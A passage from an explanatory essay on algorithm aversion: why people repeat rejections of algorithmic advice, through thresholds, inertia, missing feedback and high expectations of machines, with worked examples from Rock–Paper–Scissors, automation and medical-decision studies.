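| Followed and drew | 0 | −0.95 |
| Followed and lost | 0.45 | −0.50 |
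| Rejected and won | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Rejected and drew | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rejected and lost | 0.28 | −0.68 |

Players tended to repeat their previous choice, whether they had followed the program's advice or rejected it. In the first table, players who had followed contradicting advice followed it again 74.0% of the time on average, and players who had rejected it rejected it again 71.9% of the time. The last column alone might suggest that only following persists. Players who followed the program and lost are still 0.50 below players who rejected it and drew, so even a loss didn't break their tendency to follow.

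The result about forgone outcomes also depends on the comparison group. Gill and colleagues write that losing after rejecting advice "even increases" the likelihood of rejecting it again, unless the program's move would have won. That increase is relative to players who followed the advice and drew. Players who rejected the advice and lost were less likely to reject it again than players who rejected it and drew, whether the program's move would have drawn or won.

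Learning that the other move would have won also had an effect of nearly the same size whether players had followed or rejected the advice. When players followed the program and lost, learning that their own move would have won, rather than drawn, raised the log-odds of rejecting advice by 0.48. When they rejected the advice and lost, learning that the program's move would have won lowered the log-odds by 0.43. If players were making excuses for their own errors, we might expect the second effect to be clearly smaller.

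### The asymmetry that remains

One difference between the two groups remains after the change of starting point. Players who followed the program and won were more likely to follow it again than those who followed it and drew, by 0.71 in log-odds. Players who rejected the advice and won were no more likely to reject it again than those who rejected it and drew.

Gill and colleagues take this to mean that rejecters were too easily satisfied with a draw. But rejecters also gave their own judgement no extra credit for a win, which is odd for people biased in their own favour. Both readings fit the same numbers, and we would need to know how a rejecter should react to a draw to choose between them.

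If a player rejected the program's advice and drew when its move would have won, that should count in the program's favour. Players were somewhat less likely to reject again after such a draw than after one in which the program's move would have lost, but the difference of 0.32 in log-odds was not significant. Rejecters may therefore have overlooked some of the program's successes. The article doesn't give the matching estimate for players who followed the advice and drew, because it uses all those rounds as its baseline. Followers may have been just as likely to overlook wins they missed by following the advice.

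Studies of the game without advice suggest that people don't normally treat draws like wins. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), 31 people played 225 rounds against a computer that chose its moves at random. They tended to change their move after a draw as well as after a loss. If that is the usual reaction, the rejecters' calm after a draw needs explaining.

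The comparison is loose, though, because a player can change from rock to paper and still be rejecting the program's advice. The usual reaction may also be less common than assumed. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* reports an experiment in which players facing opponents they could not exploit showed no such tendency as a group, and the expected pattern was about as rare among individuals as unbiased play.

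### Habits that persist and people who differ

The percentages in the first table also combine two kinds of persistence. A player may reject advice because she rejected it last time, or because she is generally inclined to reject it.

Suppose half the players reject contradicting advice 25% of the time and the other half reject it 75% of the time, and none of them pays any attention to the previous round. Over 100 rounds of contradicting advice, a player of the first type rejects 25 times and a player of the second type 75 times. Three quarters of all rejections therefore come from the second type, and the average chance that another rejection follows is

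0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5%

By the same reasoning, the chance of rejecting advice after following it in the previous round is 37.5%. Someone who pooled all the rounds would see a strong tendency to repeat the last decision, although no player in the example has one.

Economists have the same problem when they study employment. People with a job this year are more likely to have one next year, either because working makes it easier to stay in work or because some people are consistently more employable. Dobronyi, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, call the first kind of persistence "true" and the second "spurious".

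Dobronyi and colleagues warn that allowing for stable differences by estimating a separate constant for each person can bias the other estimates when the data cover only a few periods. This should be a much smaller problem in the Rock–Paper–Scissors experiment, where each player contributes up to 49 pairs of rounds.

Roughly half of the players' apparent persistence in rejecting advice came from stable differences between players, and the rest seems to be a real tendency to repeat the last decision. Across all advice, players who had drawn rejected the next recommendation 56.3% of the time if they had just rejected one and 28.1% of the time if they had not. That gap is about 1.2 in log-odds, but it falls to 0.55 in the regression that compares players with themselves.

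Such differences are plausible, since *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* links patterns in people's repeated play to their traits. They also affect how we should interpret the suggested high threshold, because a player who rejects four out of five recommendations throughout the game may need a lot of evidence to change her mind, or she may have a low opinion of the program.

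Distinguishing a high threshold from habit would require longer runs of losses, as with the bakers Ben and Clara, but the published regressions go back only one round. Gill and colleagues have made their data public, so someone else could check.

### How little 50 rounds can teach

Rejecting good advice for 50 rounds sounds stubborn. But the program's advantage was so small that the players would have struggled to notice it.

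According to Gill and colleagues, always following the advice raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, the average score rose from about 0.955 to 1.046 points per round.

Luck moves the score far more than that. The standard deviation of the score in a single round is about 0.81 points. The average over many rounds varies less, in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. For a gain of 0.091 to reach the usual standard for statistical significance, the number of rounds has to be about

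(1.96 × 0.81 / 0.091)² ≈ 304

The players had 50 rounds. Even 304 would be enough only for a player who already knew her exact average without the program. If she had to estimate both averages by comparing her own move with the program's in each round, she would need about twice as many. After 50 rounds, she would still have a better than one-in-four chance of finding that her own choices had outscored the program's.

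Little money was at stake, too. The researchers paid for only three rounds from each set, so a player who always followed the advice would earn about €0.27 more, on average, than one who never did.

A single loss is even weaker evidence. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the program has this small advantage over her or that she has it over the program. Her own choices would lose 35.3% of the time in the first case and 30.6% in the second. One loss should therefore raise the probability she gives to the program being better from 50% to about 54%.

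By that standard, it is not surprising that 58.0% of players who lost after rejecting the advice rejected it again. It is more surprising that 42.0% switched to following it, and that 37.1% of followers switched to rejecting it after the program was wrong. Both groups seem to have read too much into one round, though players may have had reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as suspecting that the opponent had worked out their pattern. Still, such strong reactions to a single result make it hard to argue that people need unusually strong evidence before they change.

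Players had some earlier evidence about the program, because they had already played 50 rounds against it. Their scores in those rounds didn't predict how often they later rejected its advice when playing a human, and Gill and colleagues suggest that a high threshold would explain this too. But the scores were weak evidence, because chance alone typically moves a 50-round score by nearly six points, more than the four and a half points that players stood to gain by always following the advice.

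The experiment still shows under-reliance, because a player who knew the program's true record should have followed its advice every time. But it doesn't show that the players had enough evidence to realize this.

### Players who were familiar with algorithms

After the game, participants answered questions about themselves. Four of their answers made up a measure of familiarity with algorithms: how much programming they knew, how useful they found recommendations in online shops and on streaming platforms, and whether they thought computers could beat the best human players at games such as chess.

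Participants who scored higher on this measure, had more experience of online strategy games, or thought they were good at strategy games each tended to reject less advice. The last result is surprising because earlier studies often found that people with more expertise in a domain relied less on algorithms. It also doesn't fit the idea that people reject advice mainly because they think highly of their own play. However, participants answered the questions after all four sets, so doing well by following the program may have led some to rate their own skill or the usefulness of algorithms more highly.

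Gill and colleagues also conclude that familiar players were more sensitive to the consequences of rejecting advice. The baseline matters here too. Relative to "followed and drew", familiar players were more likely to repeat a rejection after a win or a draw, and probably after a loss too. Much of the difference is that they were more persistent in rejecting advice in general.

The results still give some support to the researchers' conclusion. A loss rather than a draw lowered the log-odds of another rejection by about 0.90 for a player one standard deviation above the average in familiarity, and by about 0.54 for a player one standard deviation below it. Both figures are again calculated from the published estimates, and the article reports no test of the difference between them.

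### When the opponent was also an algorithm

When the participants played against a second copy of the program, they rejected 43.9% of all advice and 61.3% of contradicting advice. Their reactions to results also changed.

After rejecting contradicting advice, players rejected it again 86.1% of the time if they had won, 75.0% if they had drawn and 66.6% if they had lost. A draw no longer had the same effect as a win. After following contradicting advice, they rejected it next time 26.0% of the time if they had won, 37.2% if they had drawn and 38.9% if they had lost, so rejection was only slightly more common after a loss than after a draw.

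In the regressions, a loss rather than a draw shifted the log-odds by 0.24 among players who had rejected the advice, but by only 0.02 among players who had followed it. So in this set, players barely reacted to losses after following the program but did react to losses after rejecting its advice, which is close to the opposite of being stricter with the algorithm.

The 88 people who produced the main results also played this set, with the same program advising them. If they had a general tendency to forgive themselves and blame algorithms, it should have appeared here too. It did not, so the pattern against human opponents looks more like a result of that situation.

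Gill and colleagues suggest that players saw less point in the advice because an adviser can only make the match even against an equally strong opponent. This could explain the higher rejection rate without any change in how players judged errors. Familiarity with algorithms and experience with strategy games no longer predicted rejection in this set, but players who had earlier scored better against the program rejected its advice more often.

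### Sticking with a first choice

Players always chose a move before they saw the advice. If the advice contradicted that choice, following it meant giving up their first choice, and rejecting it normally meant keeping it. People are reluctant to give up a first choice even when no algorithm is involved.

The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors, which doesn't hide it, and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times out of three.

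*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) cites research across several cultures in which 79% to 87% of people kept their first door instead of switching. Feedback helps only somewhat. In the experiments that Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015) review in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, people switched more often with practice, but a large majority still kept their first door in most rounds unless the rewards were high.

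Difficulty with probability is only part of the reason. Tubau and colleagues describe a version in which people chose between their first door and both of the other doors together, which leaves no probability puzzle to solve. People still switched only 58% of the time, compared with 41% in the standard game.

This same reluctance could explain some of the persistence in Rock–Paper–Scissors, but it can't easily explain all of it. Tubau and colleagues report that people find a win less rewarding when they have switched than when they have kept their first choice. If players felt the same way about the program's advice, a win after rejecting it should have encouraged them to reject again more than a win after following it encouraged them to follow again. Gill and colleagues instead found that a win made players more likely to follow again but not more likely to reject again.

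Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Their regressions allow for some players being generally more reluctant to follow advice, but the program never made its recommendation before the player chose. In a set where it did, a player could reject the advice without holding on to an earlier choice, so any remaining persistence could be attributed to the program.

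The players also never received advice from a person, so we can't tell how much of their behaviour depended on the adviser being an algorithm.

The players also could not turn the advice off, which may matter because people could respond differently to advice they have asked for. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants set prices in a repeated market game. In one version, they chose at the start of each game whether to adopt an algorithm that recommended prices, and those who adopted it could still override its recommendations. A Rock–Paper–Scissors experiment with the same option could show whether players who choose to have an adviser also keep rejecting its advice.

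## Why a rejection tends to be repeated

People can keep rejecting an algorithm's advice without being lenient about their own errors. Clara the baker wanted stronger evidence before using her program again, and Ben stayed away out of habit. Both could see every morning whether the program had been right, but many people who override advice never find out, which gives them a further reason to keep overriding it.

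### The same opinion, opposite decisions

Let D be a person's trust in an algorithm minus her confidence in herself at any given time. If she always went with whichever she rated higher, she would follow the advice when D was above zero and reject it when D was below zero. If she instead has a switching threshold, t, she starts following the advice only when D rises above +t and stops only when D falls below −t. In between, she repeats her last decision.

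Many thermostats work this way. The heating comes on when the room falls below 19 degrees and goes off when it rises above 21, so at 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on what the temperature was earlier.

Suppose trust rises by b points after good advice and falls by g points after bad advice, while self-confidence stays the same. Both b and g are 5, so an error counts as much as a success, and t is 12. Nina and Omar both start with D at zero and follow the advice at first. They always find out whether the advice was good, even when they reject it. Omar sees the same eight results as Nina in reverse order.

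| Round | Advice to Nina | Nina's D | Nina's next decision | Advice to Omar | Omar's D | Omar's next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 5 | Follow | Bad | −5 | Follow |
| 2 | Good | 10 | Follow | Bad | −10 | Follow |
| 3 | Good | 15 | Follow | Bad | −15 | Reject |
| 4 | Bad | 10 | Follow | Good | −10 | Reject |
| 5 | Good | 15 | Follow | Bad | −15 | Reject |
| 6 | Bad | 10 | Follow | Good | −10 | Reject |
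| 7 | Bad | 5 | Follow | Good | −5 | Reject |
| 8 | Bad | 0 | Follow | Good | 0 | Reject |

After eight rounds, Nina and Omar have both seen the program give four good recommendations and four bad ones. They have the same opinion of it, but Nina follows its advice and Omar doesn't. If the next two recommendations were good, Omar's D would be 10, so he would trust the program more than himself but still reject its advice. He would follow it again after a third good recommendation.

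Omar counts errors and successes equally, and Nina is as slow to leave the program as he is to return to it. Someone who watched only the last three rounds, in which he rejected good advice three times and learned nothing, might wrongly conclude that he was making excuses for himself.

Harsher judgement of errors would add to the delay. Suppose g is 10 and b is still 5. Someone who follows the program with D at 15 will leave after three errors in a row, while someone who rejects it with D at −15 needs six successes in a row to return. Returning takes twice as many results as leaving even though the thresholds haven't moved, so a researcher who counts results could mistake harsher judgement of errors for a higher threshold.

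Harshness can even keep people away for good. If the program is right with probability p, D stays level on average when p × b = (1 − p) × g, which means that

p = g / (b + g)

If g is 10 and b is 5, the program must be right two thirds of the time just to keep the trust it has. A program that is right 60% of the time will gradually lose its users, even those who are right only half the time themselves.

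Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues (2020) simulated something similar, without thresholds, in *Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors*. In their model, 100 people decide each evening whether to visit a bar that is pleasant if no more than 60 people come. A program advises 60 people to go and 40 to stay at home. The more a person trusts the program, the more likely they are to follow its advice. Trust rises by 0.05 after good advice and falls by some multiple of that after bad advice.

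When an error lowered trust by up to 1.4 times as much as a success raised it, all 100 runs of the simulation ended with everyone obeying. At 1.5 times, only 60 runs did, and above 1.6 times none did. The change came around 1.5 because the bar is pleasant when everyone obeys, so the advice was good for the 60 people who went and bad for the 40 who missed out. Gains and losses in trust therefore balance when an error counts 60/40, or 1.5, times as much as a success. When an error counted twice as much, people rejected about 70% of the advice. The simulation shows how judging errors harshly would affect obedience, but it didn't measure how harshly real people judge them.

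### Running a juice plant

The idea that reliance depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence comes from research on industrial automation. In 1992, Lee and Moray had operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant that developed faults. Based on the operators' reactions, they proposed that whether people choose manual or automatic control depends on their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own ability to control the plant manually.

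*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) summarises that study and a 1994 sequel. Faults lowered trust gradually, and trust was slow to recover afterwards. It never fully recovered when the automatic control of a pump became more reliable again. In the 1994 study, operators' use of automatic control depended on the gap between trust and self-confidence, and also on whether they had already been using it. We would expect past use to have this extra influence if operators had thresholds like Nina's and Omar's, but habit alone would produce it too.

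Gao and Lee turned these findings into a mathematical model. They started from decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of a choice, and a preference builds up until it is strong enough to act on. The theory dealt with single decisions, and they extended it to a series in which each decision affects what the operator sees next. Leaving out some detail, the gap D changes at each step as follows:

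new D = (1 − s) × old D + s × (believed ability of the automation − believed ability of the operator) + noise

The operator switches to automatic control when D rises above a threshold and to manual control when D falls below minus that threshold. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 0.27. The number s determines how quickly trust and self-confidence respond to new beliefs. They set s at 0.5, so half of the old gap carries over at each step.

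Suppose an operator is on manual control with D at −0.4, then comes to believe that the automation is better than she is by 0.4. Ignoring noise, D moves to 0, then 0.2, then 0.3, and she switches at the third step. If she believed the automation was better by only 0.25, D would level off at 0.25 and she would stay on manual control indefinitely, despite believing that the automation was better. A threshold can therefore delay a return to the algorithm, or prevent it when the algorithm's advantage is small.

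Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice plant over three days. The operators controlled two pumps and a heater, and tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. Each four-minute trial started under automatic control, and operators could switch between automatic and manual control whenever they liked. In some sets of trials the automatic control developed faults, and in others the manual control did. The faults grew from trial to trial.

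The operators mostly spent a whole trial in one mode or the other. The model reproduced this pattern and accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the four versions of the experiment. In the version that Gao and Lee examined most closely, removing the threshold reduced the figure from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching modes within a trial. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced it to 4%, because the simulated operators then never changed their first decision.

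This is decent evidence that operators wait for a clear difference before switching, but it's weaker than the percentages make it look. Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted the data, and they point out that a good fit is not a sufficient test. The operators also tended to prefer automatic control, so their reluctance to switch often kept them using it.

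### Two urns and no algorithm

People also repeat choices when no algorithm or advice is involved. In *Inertia and Decision Making*, Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016) studied the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome, which they call decision inertia.

In the first study, 45 students at the University of Cologne drew balls from two urns on a screen, earning 18 cents for each ball of the winning colour. Each urn held six balls. In each round, one urn had two winning balls and the other had four, and the left and right urns were equally likely to be the one with four. The students knew this but didn't know which urn had four. They drew one ball, saw its colour, put it back and then drew again from either urn, with the contents unchanged.

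A winning ball from the left urn raises the probability that the left urn is the better one from 1/2 to 2/3. Drawing from it again then wins with probability

(2/3 × 4/6) + (1/3 × 2/6) = 5/9

and drawing from the other urn wins with probability 4/9. After a losing ball the figures are reversed, so the student should stay after a win and switch after a loss. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, and someone who was merely careless would make both kinds of mistake equally often.

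The students wrongly stayed after 22% of losses but wrongly switched after only 10% of wins. They also took longer over the second draw, on average, when switching was correct.

The students chose the first urn themselves in half of the rounds, and the computer chose it in the rest. The error rates were 24% and 9% after the students' own choices, and 21% and 12% after the computer's. The researchers didn't detect this difference with one of their tests in the first study, but using regressions, they found stronger inertia after free choices in both that study and a second one with 44 students.

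In the second study, the right choice in some rounds was counterintuitive, because a win from one urn was a sign that the other was even better. After freely choosing that urn, students wrongly stayed with it 74% of the time when they won and wrongly left it 48% of the time when they lost. When the computer had chosen the urn, the rates were 63% and 60%, which did not differ reliably. These comparisons include only 25 students, because the others never picked that urn when they had the choice.

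Students who said in a questionnaire that they liked to be consistent in their words and deeds showed more inertia. This finding and the effect of free choice suggest that inertia comes partly from a wish to stand by one's own decisions. There may be other causes, since people also repeat themselves in much simpler tasks. *Multiscale Computation and Dynamic Attention in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Akaishi and colleagues in which people judged which of two directions something was moving in. Their earlier answers biased their later ones, and the bias built up over successive trials.

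If people repeat their choices of urn, we should expect them also to repeat their choice to follow or reject advice, whatever they think of algorithms. To show that a repeated rejection reflects distrust of an algorithm, a researcher would have to find that people who reject an algorithm's advice repeat their choice more often than people who follow it, or than people who reject the same advice from a person.

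The comparison with urns has two weak points. The students in the first study showed only modest inertia and responded correctly to 78% of their losses, whereas Ben ignores results completely. They also repeated a concrete action, while a player who rejects advice twice may play rock the first time and paper the second. Inertia can explain her behaviour only if she is repeating something more abstract, such as relying on herself.

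### Warnings that nobody checks

A doctor who dismisses a program's warning and orders no test may never learn whether the patient was ill. If she was wrong, she isn't forgiving her own error, because she doesn't know she made one.

Denrell and March (2001) described the general problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March explained resistance to change without assuming the character traits people usually blame for it, such as an unwillingness to change.

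People tend to repeat a rejection because they return to what they think is good and avoid what they think is bad. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such a learner corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Someone who overrates an algorithm keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it stops using it and learns nothing more about it.

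Suppose a program is right 60% of the time and its user is right half the time. She tries it three times and gives it up if it is wrong at least twice. The chance of that is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352

About 35% of such users would abandon a program that is better than they are and never find out that it is better. This can happen even when they have no bias against the program and judge every result they see correctly. Denrell also extends the argument to people who use an option less, rather than abandon it, when they think it's worse. They still learn about it, but from fewer observations.

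Whether people keep rejecting a machine can depend on whether they can see how it performs without using it. Gao and Lee contrast radar, which air traffic controllers can watch even when they don't act on it, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, whose performance people can see only by using it. In their simulations, automation developed faults and then recovered. Simulated operators who could always see its performance went back to it sooner than those who could see it only while using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments and slowly in others.

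*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) raises the same possibility for a task in which an algorithm advises people as they repeatedly choose among ten boxes with unknown average rewards. Someone who starts out sceptical and ignores the advice may have fewer chances to find out how good it is. In the experiment, the advice improved people's choices on the whole, so early scepticism can't have kept everyone from using it.

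A rejection can also make a person lose knowledge she already had. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a decision-maker whose information gets more precise each time she accepts an opportunity and falls back to a basic level whenever she rejects one. A manager who had learned which of a program's recommendations to trust might lose that skill if she stopped using the program for a while.

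### A doctor who can't make up her mind

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) reaches a different conclusion with a more detailed model. In the model, a doctor supervises a program that recommends for or against a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the program is better or worse than she is, but she assigns a probability to its being better. For each patient, she forms her own view, sees the program's recommendation and uses that probability to combine the two. She orders the biopsy if the patient seems likely enough to be ill. She finds out whether the patient was ill, and so whether the program was right, only if she orders the biopsy. Otherwise, her belief about the program doesn't change.

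These numbers are invented to fit the model. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The doctor suspects illness in 80% of the ill patients and 15% of the healthy ones, and orders a biopsy when the chance of illness is at least 15%. If the program is better than she is, it flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. If it is worse, it flags 70% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Her mistakes and the program's are independent.

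With these numbers, she does whatever the program recommends if she thinks it is at least 74% likely to be the better judge. If she thinks this is at most 27% likely, she does whatever she would have done without the program. In between, she orders a biopsy only when she and the program both suspect illness.

Suppose the program is better, and she starts convinced of it. She follows all of its recommendations, so she orders biopsies for the 180 patients it flags, of whom 90 are ill and 90 are healthy. The better kind of program is more likely to flag an ill patient, so each correct warning multiplies her odds that the program is better by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The worse kind is twice as likely to flag a healthy patient, so each false alarm halves those odds. One correct warning and one false alarm together multiply the odds by about 0.64, so she loses faith in the program as the biopsy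 results come in, even though it is the better kind.

She does not see the evidence that would restore her trust in the program. The program also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, and each of those results would have raised the odds in its favour a little if she had counted it. Across all 1,000 patients, the evidence clearly favours the program.

Once her belief falls below 74%, she orders biopsies only for patients whom the program flags and she also suspects. About 86 of the 1,000 patients meet both conditions, and 72 of them are ill. The program's visible record now looks excellent, so her belief rises. She goes back to following all its advice, and the false alarms mount up again.

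de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this goes on for ever when the program is better and illness is rare enough. With the numbers above, "rare enough" means that fewer than about 23% of patients are ill. When illness is more common, the doctor eventually becomes sure that the program is better. If the program is actually worse than she is and illness is common, she may end up wrongly convinced that it's better. Giving the doctor a moderate mistrust of the program shifts the points at which she changes her behaviour, but the same kinds of outcome remain.

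So the model predicts that rejection will recur, whereas the simple hot stove explanation predicts that it will be permanent. The doctor does not permanently ignore a good program, because the biopsies she orders on her own judgement also show her how well the program would have done. She could ignore it permanently only if her own decisions revealed nothing about it.

The result also depends on her treating a selected set of cases as if it weren't selected, which is an easy mistake in a busy clinic. Half of the better program's warnings are correct, compared with 28% of the worse program's. If she remembered that she was seeing only warnings and compared her results with those figures, one correct warning and one false alarm would together raise the odds that the program is the better one by about 24%, and she would learn the truth.

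### How to tell them apart

A high threshold, inertia and missing feedback can all produce the same run of rejections, but they lead to different predictions about what would end it. The table covers each cause acting alone.

| | High threshold | Inertia | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long run of visible evidence for the algorithm | Ends the rejection | Makes no difference | Ends the rejection |
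| Showing people what the rejected advice would have achieved | Helps only once enough evidence builds up | Makes no difference | Removes the cause |
| People who follow the advice | Persist too | Persist too | Persist less, because they see its errors |
| Someone else made the last decision | Makes no difference | Weakens the persistence | Makes no difference |

Missing feedback can't explain the repeated rejections in Rock–Paper–Scissors, because players saw after every round how the rejected move would have done. A very high threshold doesn't explain them well either, since many players changed course after a single loss. Inertia fits the finding that players who followed the advice and players who rejected it repeated their decisions about equally often. A researcher could test inertia by having the computer decide, in randomly chosen rounds, whether to follow the advice. If players then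 repeated the computer's rejections less often than their own, a wish to be consistent would be a likely reason.

Liu, Yue, Leung and Zhang also reported field evidence in 2022 that store managers kept their first attitude to an algorithm after good results. If the managers knew about those results, missing feedback does not explain why their attitudes persisted. A high threshold or inertia could explain it, but the managers may also have disagreed from the start, with some needing far more persuading than others.

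Real cases probably combine several causes. A doctor with a high threshold needs to see many results before she returns to a program, so she may wait for years if she sees only a few. Feelings such as regret or fear of blame could also raise her threshold.

### When it makes sense to wait

*The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* points out that repeating a choice can be efficient, because looking for something better takes time, effort and money. How much evidence a person should want before switching depends on the switching costs and how long the benefit will last.

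Suppose a baker like Clara has a program that is right in either 60% or 40% of the cases where it disagrees with her, that both are equally likely at first, and that each wrong decision costs her €5. Over the next 100 disagreements, following the program would gain her €100 on average if its rate is 60% and lose her €100 if it is 40%. If she has to pay €60 to return to the program and must then follow it for all 100, returning is worthwhile only when she is at least 80% sure that it is the better kind. Starting from 50%, she reaches that point once the program has been right four more times than it has been wrong. If returning were free and she could stop at any time, a lead of one would be enough. If only 50 disagreements remained, no amount of evidence would justify the fee, because even the better program would gain her only €50 on average.

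Noisy results are a less straightforward excuse. They are a good reason to wait if the person would otherwise react to every result. Suppose the program is right in 60% of disagreements, and someone follows it whenever it was right last time and rejects it whenever it was wrong. She makes the right decision only 52% of the time. If she waits for three results in a row against her current policy before changing it, she is right almost 55% of the time. Always following the program would raise that to 60%, but she doesn't know that. Waiting for three results also means that once she has stopped following the program, she takes nine disagreements on average to start again.

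Someone who remembers all the results and weighs each one properly has already allowed for the noise in them. If she can see all the results and loses nothing by switching, she should follow either the algorithm or her own judgement, whichever has the better record, however small the lead. If she can see how good the algorithm's advice is only by following it, she has reason to try it even when it looks slightly worse than her own judgement, as long as errors do little harm and she has many decisions left to make.

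## Why the algorithm is held to a higher standard

Habit, high thresholds and missing feedback could keep people away from human advisers as well as algorithms. People may also expect more of an algorithm than of themselves, and so not go back to it even when its record is one they would consider good enough if it were their own.

### The appeal of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, so each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

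Suppose that the loss a person feels is the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then has a felt loss of 2.0. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so her average error is 5 and her average felt loss is

(√0 + √10) / 2 = 1.58

Someone who feels errors this way prefers the human, who is the worse forecaster but is sometimes perfect. The same preference holds without the square root, as long as the felt loss is the error raised to a power below about 0.76. At a power of 1, every unit of error counts the same and the person prefers the algorithm.

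The preference counts against algorithms most when outcomes are hard to predict. In a fully predictable task, a good algorithm would always be exactly right. A human who was off by 0 or 2 with equal chance would again be worse by 1 on average, but now her errors would also feel worse, averaging 0.71 against the algorithm's 0.

Dietvorst and Bharti report nine studies with 4,820 participants. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes some of them. In one, people paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, the researchers varied how unpredictable the task was and let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best strategy. Participants chose their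 own forecasts more often when the task was more unpredictable, even though unpredictability makes a perfect forecast less likely for anyone. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

The belief that a person is more likely than an algorithm to be exactly or nearly right is often false. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was exactly or nearly right more often than people were, in both the MBA task and the airline task. People who wanted near-perfect answers should therefore have bet on the model. That preference can explain the bets on the human only if people also overrated their own chances of being exactly right.

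Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, measured how people's happiness with a prediction changes with the size of its error. About 250 people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with errors of different sizes. Among those who passed a comprehension check, happiness fell by 2.52 points for the first unit of error, then by 1.05, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.51 for each further unit. If happiness fell with the square root of the error, the same first drop would be followed by drops of 1.04, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.59, so a square-root rule is a decent approximation here. When a similar group rated predictions of a die roll, nearly all of the drop came with the first unit of error.

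In another of his experiments, 501 people practised predicting the output of a "number machine" from three inputs. In each of 20 practice rounds, they saw their own prediction, a statistical model's prediction and the right answer. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their pay in one more round. Each right answer moved up or down by 1 at random. For half of the participants, the model ignored this and was always off by 1. For the others, it guessed the direction, so it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both models had the same average error and earned the same on average, but 51% of the participants who saw the sometimes-right model chose it, compared with 36% of those who saw the model that was always off by 1.

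People don't always prefer the model that is perfect more often, though. Dietvorst also found that 92% of 504 participants preferred a model that was always off by 1 to one that was exactly right in two rounds out of ten and off by 4 or 8 in the others. The square-root rule predicts this choice too, since it gives the first model a felt loss of 1.0 and the second 1.93.

This explanation is not specific to algorithms. It puts them at a disadvantage because they tend to be consistent, whereas humans, as Dietvorst told Chicago Booth, are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything". People who feel errors this way should therefore prefer an erratic program to a steady human expert with the same average error. If they chose the steady human, that would be evidence against the explanation.

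### What people expect of a machine

Some psychologists think people expect machines to be nearly infallible, a belief known as the *perfect automation schema*. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, credit the idea to Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). They also cite Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) among those who suggest that people find a machine's errors more surprising and harder to forgive than a person's. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts did expect far more of the model than of themselves.

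High expectations can explain why people's confidence in a program falls further, but not why it ends up below their confidence in a person. Suppose someone expects a program to be right 95% of the time and a colleague 60% of the time, and each then gets eight answers out of ten right. She may be disappointed in the program and impressed by the colleague, but if she only learns from the results, her estimate should fall to between 80% and 95% for the program and rise to between 60% and 80% for the colleague.

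She will rate the program lower only if she also believes that a program that errs must be faulty. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) describes the view that human errors are random, while an algorithm's error shows that the whole system is flawed. Suppose she thinks a program either works, and is right 95% of the time, or is faulty, and is right 30% of the time. She is 90% sure that it works, so she expects it to be right 88.5% of the time. After a single error, she is only 39% sure that it works and expects it to be right 55% of the time. If she is right 60% of the time herself, she will now reject its advice.

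However, one correct recommendation would then raise her estimate to 74%. All-or-nothing thinking explains why people leave an algorithm quickly, but people who think this way should also return quickly if they can see how the rejected advice would have done. Lee and Moray observed that trust recovered slowly in their simulated plant, which is evidence against this explanation.

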